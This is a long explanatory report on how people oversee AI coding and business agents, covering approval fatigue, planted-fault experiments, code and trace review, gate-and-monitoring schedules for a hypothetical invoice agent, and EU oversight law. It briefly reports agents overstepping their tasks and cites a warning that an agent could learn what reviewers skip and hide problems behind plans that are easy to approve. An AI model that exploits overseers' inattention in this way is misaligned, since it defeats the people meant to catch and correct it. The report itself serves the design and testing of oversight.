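### Permission prompts

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission to run a command, users approve 97 percent of the time, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like the rate at which doctors override drug alerts, this figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

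It also covers only the prompts that people still receive. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

People's own accounts provide better evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Since these developers reviewed code carefully, a general lack of diligence does not explain their inattention when approving actions. Code review can miss the resulting harm, because an action can delete data or expose a password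 without leaving any trace in the code.

The 61 percent includes people with different habits. It would include a developer who approves everything and one who approves every request to read a file but studies every shell command. The researchers also did not intend the sample to be representative, and they discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and receive more prompts, so this does not show that awareness makes people careless, but it suggests that warnings alone are unlikely to make developers review actions closely.

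Developers in *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) said they gave up reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, and described clicking through familiar prompts. The paper therefore warns against reading repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

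Even a rested, attentive user can be unable to judge a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt shows only the script's name and the script can contain any code, so spending longer on the prompt does not help the user judge it.

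### The planted command

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

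Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused (95 percent interval: about 11.5 to 15.7 percent). The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify a product change, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. On 14 August 2026, an automated check replaced permission prompts as the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic reports that this check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Its announcement omits details that a research paper would normally include, such as the wording of the commands and how the experimenters chose which prompt to replace.

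The most important missing number is how often testers refused harmless commands. Without it, nobody can tell whether they were poor at recognising danger or reluctant to refuse anything. If they refused 3 percent of harmless commands, the overall refusal rate among Claude Code users, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, meaning they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, but not well. If they refused 13.6 percent of harmless commands, the same rate as for dangerous ones, they could not tell the difference at all.

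The testers were also not working on their own projects. They had no files to lose and may have assumed that the test environment was safe. A developer with a live customer database has more reason to read each prompt, but may read less carefully after seeing thousands of harmless ones. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59 in every 100.

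Some harm got past manual approval in Anthropic's data from real use. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The agent had done something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Flagged sessions are not typical, however, and a model graded the harm. Users had also chosen which setting to use, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work.

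The fall from 17 to 5 percent could come from differences between testers rather than approval fatigue. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who read every prompt work more slowly and are less likely to reach 50 prompts, so the late group may include fewer of them. The invented figures below show how large this effect could be.

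| | Planted early | Planted after 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of testers who read carefully | 20% | 5% |
| Dangerous commands that careful readers refuse | 80% | 80% |
| Dangerous commands that the others refuse | 1% | 1% |
| Overall refusals | 17% | 5% |

Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, given how people respond to repeated warnings and rare targets. To confirm it, the experimenters would have to randomize the position of the planted command and compare only testers who went on to complete a similar number of prompts.

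Anthropic reports no workload ratings either, so its results cannot show whether the testers were overloaded or were approving requests without thought.

### Approving a plan and approving an action

The same users who refuse 3 percent of permission requests reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. That is probably true, but users would reject more plans than permission requests even if they studied both equally carefully. Plans often involve choices users care about, while a routine request to list the files in a folder gives them nothing to disagree with. Rejecting a plan may also only mean asking for a revision.

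Plans also take less of a developer's time than permission prompts. Suppose a job has either one plan that takes five minutes to judge or 60 prompts that take ten seconds each. The prompts take ten minutes in total, plus another five if the developer needs five seconds to resume other work after each one. The plan arrives before the work starts, when the developer is already thinking about the job, whereas the prompts are spread throughout the work.

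*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. For example, a developer might reasonably approve a plan to delete old test data and run the tests again. If the agent then deletes a folder with a similar name that holds customer records, the mistake is in the command, which the developer never saw, and not in the plan.

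Action approval can miss an agent going beyond its task, because each command may be acceptable in itself. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. To notice this at a permission prompt, the developer has to remember the goal and the earlier actions and compare the new command with both.

Plan approval and action approval are therefore poor substitutes for each other. The developers who treated a plan as a record of the finished work were relying on plan approval to verify work that had not yet been done. The rejection rates do not show which gate prevents more harm. Measuring that would require planting comparable faults in plans and in actions and counting how many of the faults people catch.

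### Reviewing finished code

People who review an agent's finished code are much stricter than people answering permission prompts, but they too approve more often as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten sets of code changes from AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. The study covered 11,429 reviews.

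| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The remaining reviews contained only comments. About half the reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less so. Reviewers also made fewer comments on specific lines of code, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

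Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload fits these results best. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as thoroughly as before. The longer delay includes the time the code waited in a queue, so it is not evidence that reviewers read more slowly.

Better code could explain the drop in comments, though. Reviewers comment mostly when they find faults, so they will write less about better code even if they read it just as carefully. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time and acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Approval did follow each person's experience more closely than the date, which counts against general improvement in the agents as the explanation. But developers also learn to give agents better instructions and more suitable tasks, so the code they review may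 improve as they gain experience.

Approval of human-written code did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient generally. A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found signs of habituation in reviewers' behaviour, but no matching decline in the language of their comments.

An experiment with known faults can show what reviewers miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the required checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent fault, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

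They fixed the silent fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39 percent. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In the two remaining successful tasks, people fixed the fault without going through these stages.

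Most failures therefore came from checking the wrong thing rather than from not checking. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a person has to consider how the code might fail. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise what it meant.

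Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign of whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence stayed at about 4.1 in both halves of the experiment, although participants fixed 28 percent of silent faults in the first half and 51 percent in the second. Asking overseers how sure they are is therefore a poor way to test whether a gate works.

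People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 in tasks where they caught the fault and 3.5 where they missed it. They also spent longer on the tasks they got right, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. They spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measuring engagement by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rank careful reviewers below careless ones. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish success from failure.

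Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less, which suggests that using agents often does not in itself teach people to check them.

Seeing the agent fail may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result needs repeating.

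The overall improvement may not carry over to ordinary work either. Participants saw their results halfway through, and at least one then suspected a trap. Two-thirds of the tasks also contained a fault, far more than most developers would expect, and people miss faults more easily when they are rare (the prevalence effect). But some participants said they made little effort because nothing was at stake.

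### Reading the agent's record of its work

Many agents produce a trace, a record of their steps that often includes explanations and screenshots. People can review the trace afterwards instead of watching the agent work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether traces help people find errors when an agent carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

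In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the existing display and found the trace long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the child's ticket price because it could not find the real one. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

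The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished work. People caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist took nearly nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others. Each format was used on different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were.

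People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. Plan approval has a similar weakness. A sensible series of steps can still include a wrong number, and a summary that omits details makes the sensible part more prominent.

The third study compared the original trace with a new display that linked a checklist to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged two correct and two incorrect answers with each display.

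| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed one, 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging by the published averages, the small gain in accuracy came only from people rejecting two fewer correct answers. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The time saving could be due to chance in a study this small, and the evidence for greater confidence is only slightly stronger. Still, it is risky to judge a display by how quick and reassuring it feels, because this one may have made people more confident in the same mistakes.

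### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users tend to replace approvals with interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data published in February, reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn is one request and the agent's response to it.)

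One reading is that these users have become skilled at monitoring. They no longer approve every harmless step, but watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong. If so, they have replaced frequent decision gates with continuous monitoring.

Other explanations fit the same figures. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request. With automatic approval, the user has to interrupt the agent instead, so interruptions will rise even if people object to its work no more often than before.

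Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs, so they could interrupt a larger share of turns and still step in less often per action. Suppose a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain 15. If the new user interrupts 5 percent of turns and the experienced user 9 percent, that is one interruption per 100 actions for the new user and 0.6 for the experienced one.

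Some of the change may not come from learning. At the time, Claude Code's default settings required approval of every action, and Anthropic notes that people may have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. People who disliked working with agents may also have stopped using them, so the experienced group may differ from the new group in more than experience.

An interruption also does not show that the user caught a mistake, since they may have remembered a requirement or changed their mind. To tell whether these users monitor well, a researcher would need to know how many harmful actions they let pass in the turns they did not interrupt. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents, which is a reason to doubt that users were paying attention during most of those turns.

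Some runs are long enough for vigilance to become a problem. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the longest runs among top users last more than 40 minutes. In laboratory watches, most of the decline in vigilance appears within half an hour, although a developer reading varied code has more to keep them interested than someone watching Mackworth's clock.

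### How hard the work feels

Most of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported a lighter workload with agents, but many also found supervising them mentally demanding. Both can be true because the agent takes over the typing and much of the searching, so difficult judgements make up a higher proportion of the developer's remaining work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that these judgements are difficult because the person has to assess each decision as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's goal, plan, earlier actions and current state. This is an argument about working memory, and the paper does not measure the load. The argument explains why a prompt that takes two seconds to answer by habit could take minutes to answer properly.

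Following an agent's plan while watching it act adds to a person's mental workload and can make them miss what is on the page. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate ordinary websites, including sites designed to manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. The display showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, so people had to divide their attention. They reported a higher cognitive load and noticed fewer of the manipulative designs because their attention had narrowed.

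The questionnaire ratings in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) allow a more direct comparison. Thirty-seven people supervised recorded runs of an agent working across several applications. With one display, they watched the screen and gave instructions through a chat window. With the other, they saw a table of what should change, what should stay the same and what the applications currently showed, with controls for pausing and undoing. The agent's recorded behaviour was the same for both.

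| Measure | Chat window | Table and controls | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload, 0 to 100 | 39.1 | 29.8 | p = 0.094 |
| Physical demand, 0 to 100 | 31.0 | 18.0 | p = 0.009 |
| Sense of control over recovery, 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.6 | p = 0.005 |
| Median time to intervene | 66 seconds | 85 seconds | p = 0.437 |

The 9-point workload difference is large enough to matter but could be due to chance. About 2 of those points come from physical demand, perhaps because people clicked controls instead of typing instructions. People also felt more in control with the table, but they did not intervene faster.

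Participants watched and occasionally intervened with both displays, so the study compares two ways of presenting a monitoring job and does not compare monitoring with approval. The scores are below the average of 52 that Grier found for monitoring tasks, but participants did only three tasks with each display and had to intervene in every task. Their job differed from that of a developer who waits through a long run in which nothing goes wrong.

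## Setting a schedule of gates and watching, and testing it

A supervision schedule states what a person does about each kind of action a system takes, and how much of the working day this uses. A designer can build one in six steps: list the actions, rank them by harm and reversibility, choose an arrangement for each, budget the operator's time, run a trial, and recheck the schedule in use.

Suppose an AI agent handles suppliers' invoices for a company and takes 600 actions in an eight-hour shift. One clerk supervises it alongside other work and needs a minute to review an action properly.

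### Listing and ranking the actions

The list should cover everything the agent has permission to do. Logs record how often each action happens, but an agent that has never deleted a supplier's record may still do so.

For each action, the designer needs to know the worst result that could plausibly follow and the last moment when somebody could prevent it. That moment is easy to misjudge. The clerk can restore a supplier's old bank details in seconds, but that won't recover the money if the agent has already paid an invoice into the wrong account.

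*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends placing checkpoints before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, that involve high uncertainty, or that affect people other than the user. A step that only reads information may need no checkpoint, though in the example this holds only as long as the agent can't pass on what it reads.

| Action | Number per shift | Worst likely result | Can someone undo it? | Arrangement |
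|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order or invoice | 400 | Agent relies on the wrong record | Nothing to undo | Later review of a sample |
| File or label an invoice | 80 | Invoice goes missing | Yes, for weeks | Later review of a sample |
| Send a supplier a routine query | 40 | Confusion or embarrassment | No, but the harm is small | Later review of a sample |
| Schedule a payment to a known supplier for the next day | 20 | Company pays the wrong sum | Until the next day's payment run | Veto window |
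| Add a payment to today's run, or pay a new supplier | 35 | Company loses the money | Rarely | Decision gate |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 15 | Later payments go to a thief | Only until the next payment | Decision gate |
| Delete a record | 10 | Company can't prove what it owes | Sometimes, from a backup | Decision gate |

### Choosing an arrangement

A decision gate suits actions that could do serious, lasting harm and that can wait for an answer. In the example, 60 actions a shift meet both conditions.

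A veto window suits actions that are usually right and that someone can cancel until a known deadline. The window must be longer than the operator's longest likely absence. The clerk has about a day to cancel a scheduled payment, which covers lunch and meetings but not a week's illness, so a colleague has to check the list when the clerk is away.

If the process can't wait, the designer needs a takeover request, and the machine has to detect the problem early enough for someone to fix it. The invoice agent alerts the clerk if it can't balance the day's payments against the ledger. The bank's deadline is fixed, so an alert ten minutes beforehand would be useless if finding the fault takes half an hour.

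Continuous monitoring is for faults that no single request would reveal and that software can't yet recognise. Each afternoon, the agent sends the approved payments to the bank over 20 minutes, while the clerk watches the running total with a stop button at hand. A payment sent twice would show up in the total, even though the clerk had correctly approved it once. If software can compare the total with the approved list, it should do this instead, because the clerk's concentration can lapse.

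Each shift, the clerk later reviews a random sample of 30 of the 540 ungated actions. This limits the damage from mistakes and shows whether the gates are in the right places.

### Budgeting the operator's time

Gating all 600 actions would take ten hours, but the clerk's shift is only eight. To finish in one shift, the clerk could spend no more than 48 seconds on each action and could do nothing else. Gating 60 actions would take one hour. The time budget also has to include the clerk's other duties and time lost to interruptions.

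| Duty | Minutes per shift |
|---|---|
| 60 gate reviews | 60 |
| Finding their place again after 60 interruptions, at 5 seconds each | 5 |
| 20 scheduled payments to check before the veto deadline | 20 |
| 30 sampled actions | 30 |
| Watching the payment run | 20 |
| Reserve for takeover requests | 15 |
| Total | 150 |

That is 31 percent of the shift, well below the 70 percent utilization that researchers use as a warning level. But the clerk's workload can exceed that level in the busiest hour. If 30 gate requests arrive in the hour of the payment run, the clerk has 50 minutes of work in that hour and must look away from the run for each review. The agent should therefore hold its requests during the 20-minute run.

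A designer can check such a budget by building a computer model of the tasks and comparing its forecasts with people's ratings. Rowan (2024), in *Assessing Cognitive Workload Prediction Models Using a Continuous Subjective Approach*, did this with 40 people doing several cockpit-like tasks at once. Every 60 seconds, they rated their workload as a percentage of the most they could handle. Ratings averaged 50.5 when they tracked a target by hand and 37.0 when the software tracked it.

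The model also predicted that automation would reduce workload, and Rowan treats this agreement as validation. But the model's forecasts averaged about 41 for manual tracking and 18 for automated tracking, a much larger benefit than people reported, although the two scales are not identical and the absolute numbers may not be comparable. The model also left out fatigue and the effort of sustained attention. A model like this can help a designer find an overloaded hour, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a quiet watch will be easy.

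### How many harmful actions get through

A schedule that fits the clerk's day may still let too much harm through. Let f be the share of harmful actions that go to a gate, and c the share of those that the operator catches there. Then:

share of harmful actions that pass = 1 − f × c

| Schedule | f | c | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate everything | 1 | 0.14 | 86% |
| Gate 60 actions | 0.8 | 0.6 | 52% |
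| Gate 60 actions, with a less careful reviewer | 0.8 | 0.175 | 86% |
| Gate 60 badly chosen actions | 0.3 | 0.6 | 82% |
| Gate 60 actions, with a perfect reviewer | 0.8 | 1 | 20% |

The 0.14 comes from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, in which testers refused 13.6 percent of the commands. 0.8 and 0.6 are only illustrations, and a designer has to measure both for their own system. With f at 0.8, the selective schedule beats gating everything only if c is above 0.14 ÷ 0.8, or 0.175.

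The clerk is likely to catch a larger share of harmful requests at a selective gate, partly because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Suppose 5 of the 600 actions are harmful, and four of those are among the 60 gated actions. About 1 in 15 requests at the selective gate should then be refused, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 if the clerk reviews everything. The clerk also has time to review each request properly. Doubling the review time to two minutes would add one hour to the selective schedule but ten hours to the full one. However, none of the experiments on AI agents measured the same people's catch rate before and after a reduction in gates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

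The formula weights all harmful actions equally. If the four harmful actions at the gates would each cost 10,000 dollars and the ungated one 100 dollars, the gates cover 80 percent of the harmful actions but over 99 percent of the potential loss. Designers should calculate f both by number of harmful actions and by potential loss.

f can also fall over time. If only payments above 1,000 dollars need approval, a fraudster can send three invoices for 900 dollars each. An agent could learn to exploit the same gap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, warns that an agent able to predict what a person won't inspect could choose plans that hide problems. A limit on each supplier's weekly total is harder to get around than a limit on single payments.

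### Running a trial with planted faults

The trial needs to last long enough for the novelty to wear off. During it, the designer plants known faults among the clerk's normal requests and counts how many the clerk refuses. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. At the invoice gate, a planted fault might be a change of bank details that doesn't match the supplier's letter. The software must be unable to make the planted change even if the clerk approves it.

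Planting two faults a shift gives 40 tests in 20 shifts. If the clerk catches 24, the catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 45 to 74 percent. That is enough to show that the selective schedule beats gating everything, provided f is close to 0.8 and the clerk would do no better than Anthropic's testers if everything came to the gate.

Whether the schedule is good enough depends on how much harm the company can accept. If it can tolerate two in five harmful actions getting through, and f is 0.8, the clerk has to catch at least 75 percent of those that reach the gates. To be confident of that, the designer would want the whole interval above 75 percent, which takes at least 52 catches in 60 tests. If the company can't accept even one in five getting through, no reviewer can meet the target at these gates, and the company has to gate more actions or take some powers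 away from the agent.

The designer also needs to count refusals of harmless requests, because a clerk who refused 60 percent of all requests at random would still catch about 60 percent of the planted faults.

Planted faults can make operators look better at catching faults than they normally are, because they make faults more common. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues report that students monitoring simulated gauges caught about 91 percent of the automation's failures when it failed often, and 80 percent when it failed less often. A trial should therefore use few planted faults, spread over many shifts.

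Measuring f is harder because it requires finding the harmful actions that nobody sent to a gate. Over 20 shifts, the clerk samples 600 of 10,800 ungated actions. Finding one harmful action among them would suggest about 18 in total, but the true number could plausibly be from 1 to 100. If a careful second check finds 80 harmful actions at the gates over the same period, f could be anywhere from 44 to 99 percent. The designer can narrow this range by sampling more heavily where harm is most likely and by tracing every complaint to the action that caused it.

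### Rechecking in use

A schedule that passed its trial can stop working when the agent gets a new model or new permissions, when the number of invoices rises, or when a different clerk takes over. Each of these changes is a reason to repeat the tests.

Problems can show up in the log before the next test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching it for signs of unthinking approval, such as reviews that take no longer for complex requests than for simple ones. They also suggest comparing the agent's summaries of its work with the raw record of its actions.

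Reviewers also get faster as they gain skill, so these signs can justify planting more faults but don't prove carelessness. The paper acknowledges that recording how long a clerk looks at each request is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge the clerk's productivity. If clerks know that short reviews count against them, some will leave the window open while they do something else, and the measure will lose its value.

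### Breaks and rotation

The same paper proposes limiting fatigue through enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes work among several people. It recommends using missed test items to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The paper doesn't test how long breaks should be or how often they should come.

Older vigilance research gives a rough guide for continuous monitoring. Most of the decline in detection happens within the first half hour, and Mackworth's watchers recovered completely after a half-hour break. The clerk's 20-minute watch over the payment run is shorter than that, though detection can still decline somewhat. If someone had to watch all day, two people could alternate every 30 minutes, with 15 handovers in an eight-hour shift. If each handover needs a five-minute overlap so the next person can catch up, the company pays for an extra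 75 minutes of work a day.

The evidence is weaker for decision gates. A break would probably help a tired clerk, but it would do little for one who has learned that approval is nearly always right.

Rotation can also preserve skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. If the clerk processes a few invoices by hand each week, they keep the knowledge to notice a strange one. This practice addresses Bainbridge's complaint that operators lose the skills they need to take over.

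### Automation that adapts to the operator

Unlike breaks, which follow a timetable, adaptive automation changes the division of work according to the operator's state. If the operator's attention seems to be fading, the system can return some of the work to the operator.

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 14 professional controllers in Italy. Each controller supervised two 45-minute simulations of traffic around Munich airport. In one, automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, software used EEG recordings to estimate the controller's vigilance every five minutes. When the estimate was low, the controller had to do more by hand, answer questions about the traffic and manage a larger area, and the display pointed out aircraft they had not looked at.

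| Measure | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in EEG vigilance score, first five minutes to last | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Share of time with low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 38 | 43 |

Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner with adaptive automation (p = 0.045). Workload did not differ statistically significantly, but a small increase would not be surprising, because the system worked by giving controllers more to do.

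The vigilance result is less convincing than it looks. The EEG score that triggered the changes was also the main measure of success. To calibrate it, the researchers labelled the first five minutes of a 15-minute session as high vigilance and the last five as low, so the score may partly reflect how long or how actively someone has been working. They had no measure of how well the controllers managed traffic. Four of the researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company in this field.

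The experiment also can't show that the EEG was necessary. Handing work back every ten minutes, whatever the controller's state, might have worked just as well. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a comparison in which the changes came at random.

In the first experiment of the NASA-funded study by Bailey and colleagues, some students' EEG signals determined when software took over a tracking task. Each of the other students received the same sequence of changes as one of these students, regardless of their own EEG. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, workload or overall situation awareness. Having the changes follow their own EEG seemed to improve situation awareness only in students who tended to trust automation. With 36 students in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives designers little reason to use operators'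 EEG to time the changes.

In the second experiment, students could press a key to hand the tracking task over to automation for 10 seconds whenever they wanted. Their workload averaged 73.5, compared with 60.5 for students who received the same periods of automation without having to ask (p = 0.016). They also did worse at a separate fuel-management task. Bailey and colleagues think that deciding when to ask for help was an extra task.

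This may apply mainly when the help is so brief. A student who wanted one minute of relief had to press the key six times, and most students kept the tracking task automated only about 7 percent of the time. In the study by Vogl and colleagues, army aviators who decided about each handoff after a switch changed colour reported no higher workload than aviators whose tasks switched automatically. The results may differ because the aviators got a signal, while the students had to notice for themselves that they needed help.

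For the invoice agent, simple rules are better than brain recordings. The agent could hold non-urgent requests when more than five are waiting and release them later. The clerk should be able to change the limit, but shouldn't have to keep adjusting it.

### Friction, and who is responsible for it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. People who rarely do the work lose skill, and people who approve plans all day stop thinking about each approval. If developers then treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, the agent may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct. They conclude that telling users to be careful is not enough, and that developers and employers also have duties.

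Developers should add friction by requiring deliberate effort at the points where it matters. For example, the clerk could phone the supplier and type in the new account number before seeing the agent's version. The clerk would then have a clear expectation to compare with the agent's proposal. Olson and Sarter found that pilots missed errors because they lacked one. Developers could also ask the reviewer a short question, such as what the approval assumes, or offer a choice between several options instead of a single recommendation. The paper also recommends grouping related actions into one review and leaving mechanical checks to software.

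Employers should arrange breaks and training, choose overseers who know the work, and remove targets that reward fast approval. They should also make sure that overseers don't benefit personally from the decisions they oversee. If the clerk's bonus depends on how many invoices the department pays, someone else should approve the payments. These arrangements work even when the overseer is too tired to notice that their judgement has slipped.

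The main objection to friction is that it takes time and attention that automation was supposed to save. Shi and DiFranzo point out that approving each step interrupts long tasks and can lead people to consent out of habit, with little scrutiny. The added time depends heavily on which actions get the friction. If the phone call takes two minutes, making it for the 15 changes of bank details adds half an hour to the clerk's shift, whereas adding two minutes to all 600 actions would add 20 hours. People may also resist friction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that users like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance.

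Their paper also answers other objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They accept that better explanations would help, but note that a tired reader may not use them and that an explanation can increase misplaced trust.

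The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence that overseeing agents causes lasting harm is thin. It includes developers' own accounts and a brain-recording study of people writing essays with AI, which is a different activity from overseeing agents. Not all of the proposals depend on that claim. For example, a phone call before changing bank details is worth considering even if the clerk's skills are intact.

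### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, some of these duties will become law. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
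- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. They should deal especially with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements.

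Article 14 sets no workload limits, such as a maximum number of decisions an hour, a minimum time for a review or a maximum length for a watch. It also does not generally require a decision gate, so continuous monitoring with a stop button could fit the wording. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the organisation may not act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some law-enforcement and border uses are exempt if the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

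The word "effectively" gives an assessor grounds to ask whether the overseer has enough time, but the article doesn't specify how much is enough. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof, but a chart that names the overseer doesn't show that they can do the job.

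These rules do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that ranks job applicants would.

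### Pass and fail criteria

An assessor can seldom judge a schedule from published documents, and so has to test the running system. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and other public sources on AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's actions, but only 6 clearly showed where checkpoints were placed. They chose sources rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and developers may have controls they don't describe.

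The table gives criteria for the invoice agent. The company has to set the numbers before the trial, based on the harm it can accept, because no law or standard supplies them. Failing any of the first three tests is enough to reject the schedule, since good reviewing can't make up for a gate that doesn't work.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leave gated requests unanswered for longer than any planned absence | Every action stays blocked | Any action goes ahead |
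| Refuse a request of each kind | The action doesn't happen, by any route | The agent carries it out anyway or finds another way |
| Compare the action list with the agent's permissions and log | Every possible action has an arrangement, and software blocks new kinds | The agent can do something that nobody has listed |
| Measure the busiest hour | Supervision and other duties together take no more than 70% of it | They take more, or gate requests arrive during the payment run |
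| Plant faults at the gates | The whole 95% interval for the catch rate is above 75% | Any of the interval is below 75% |
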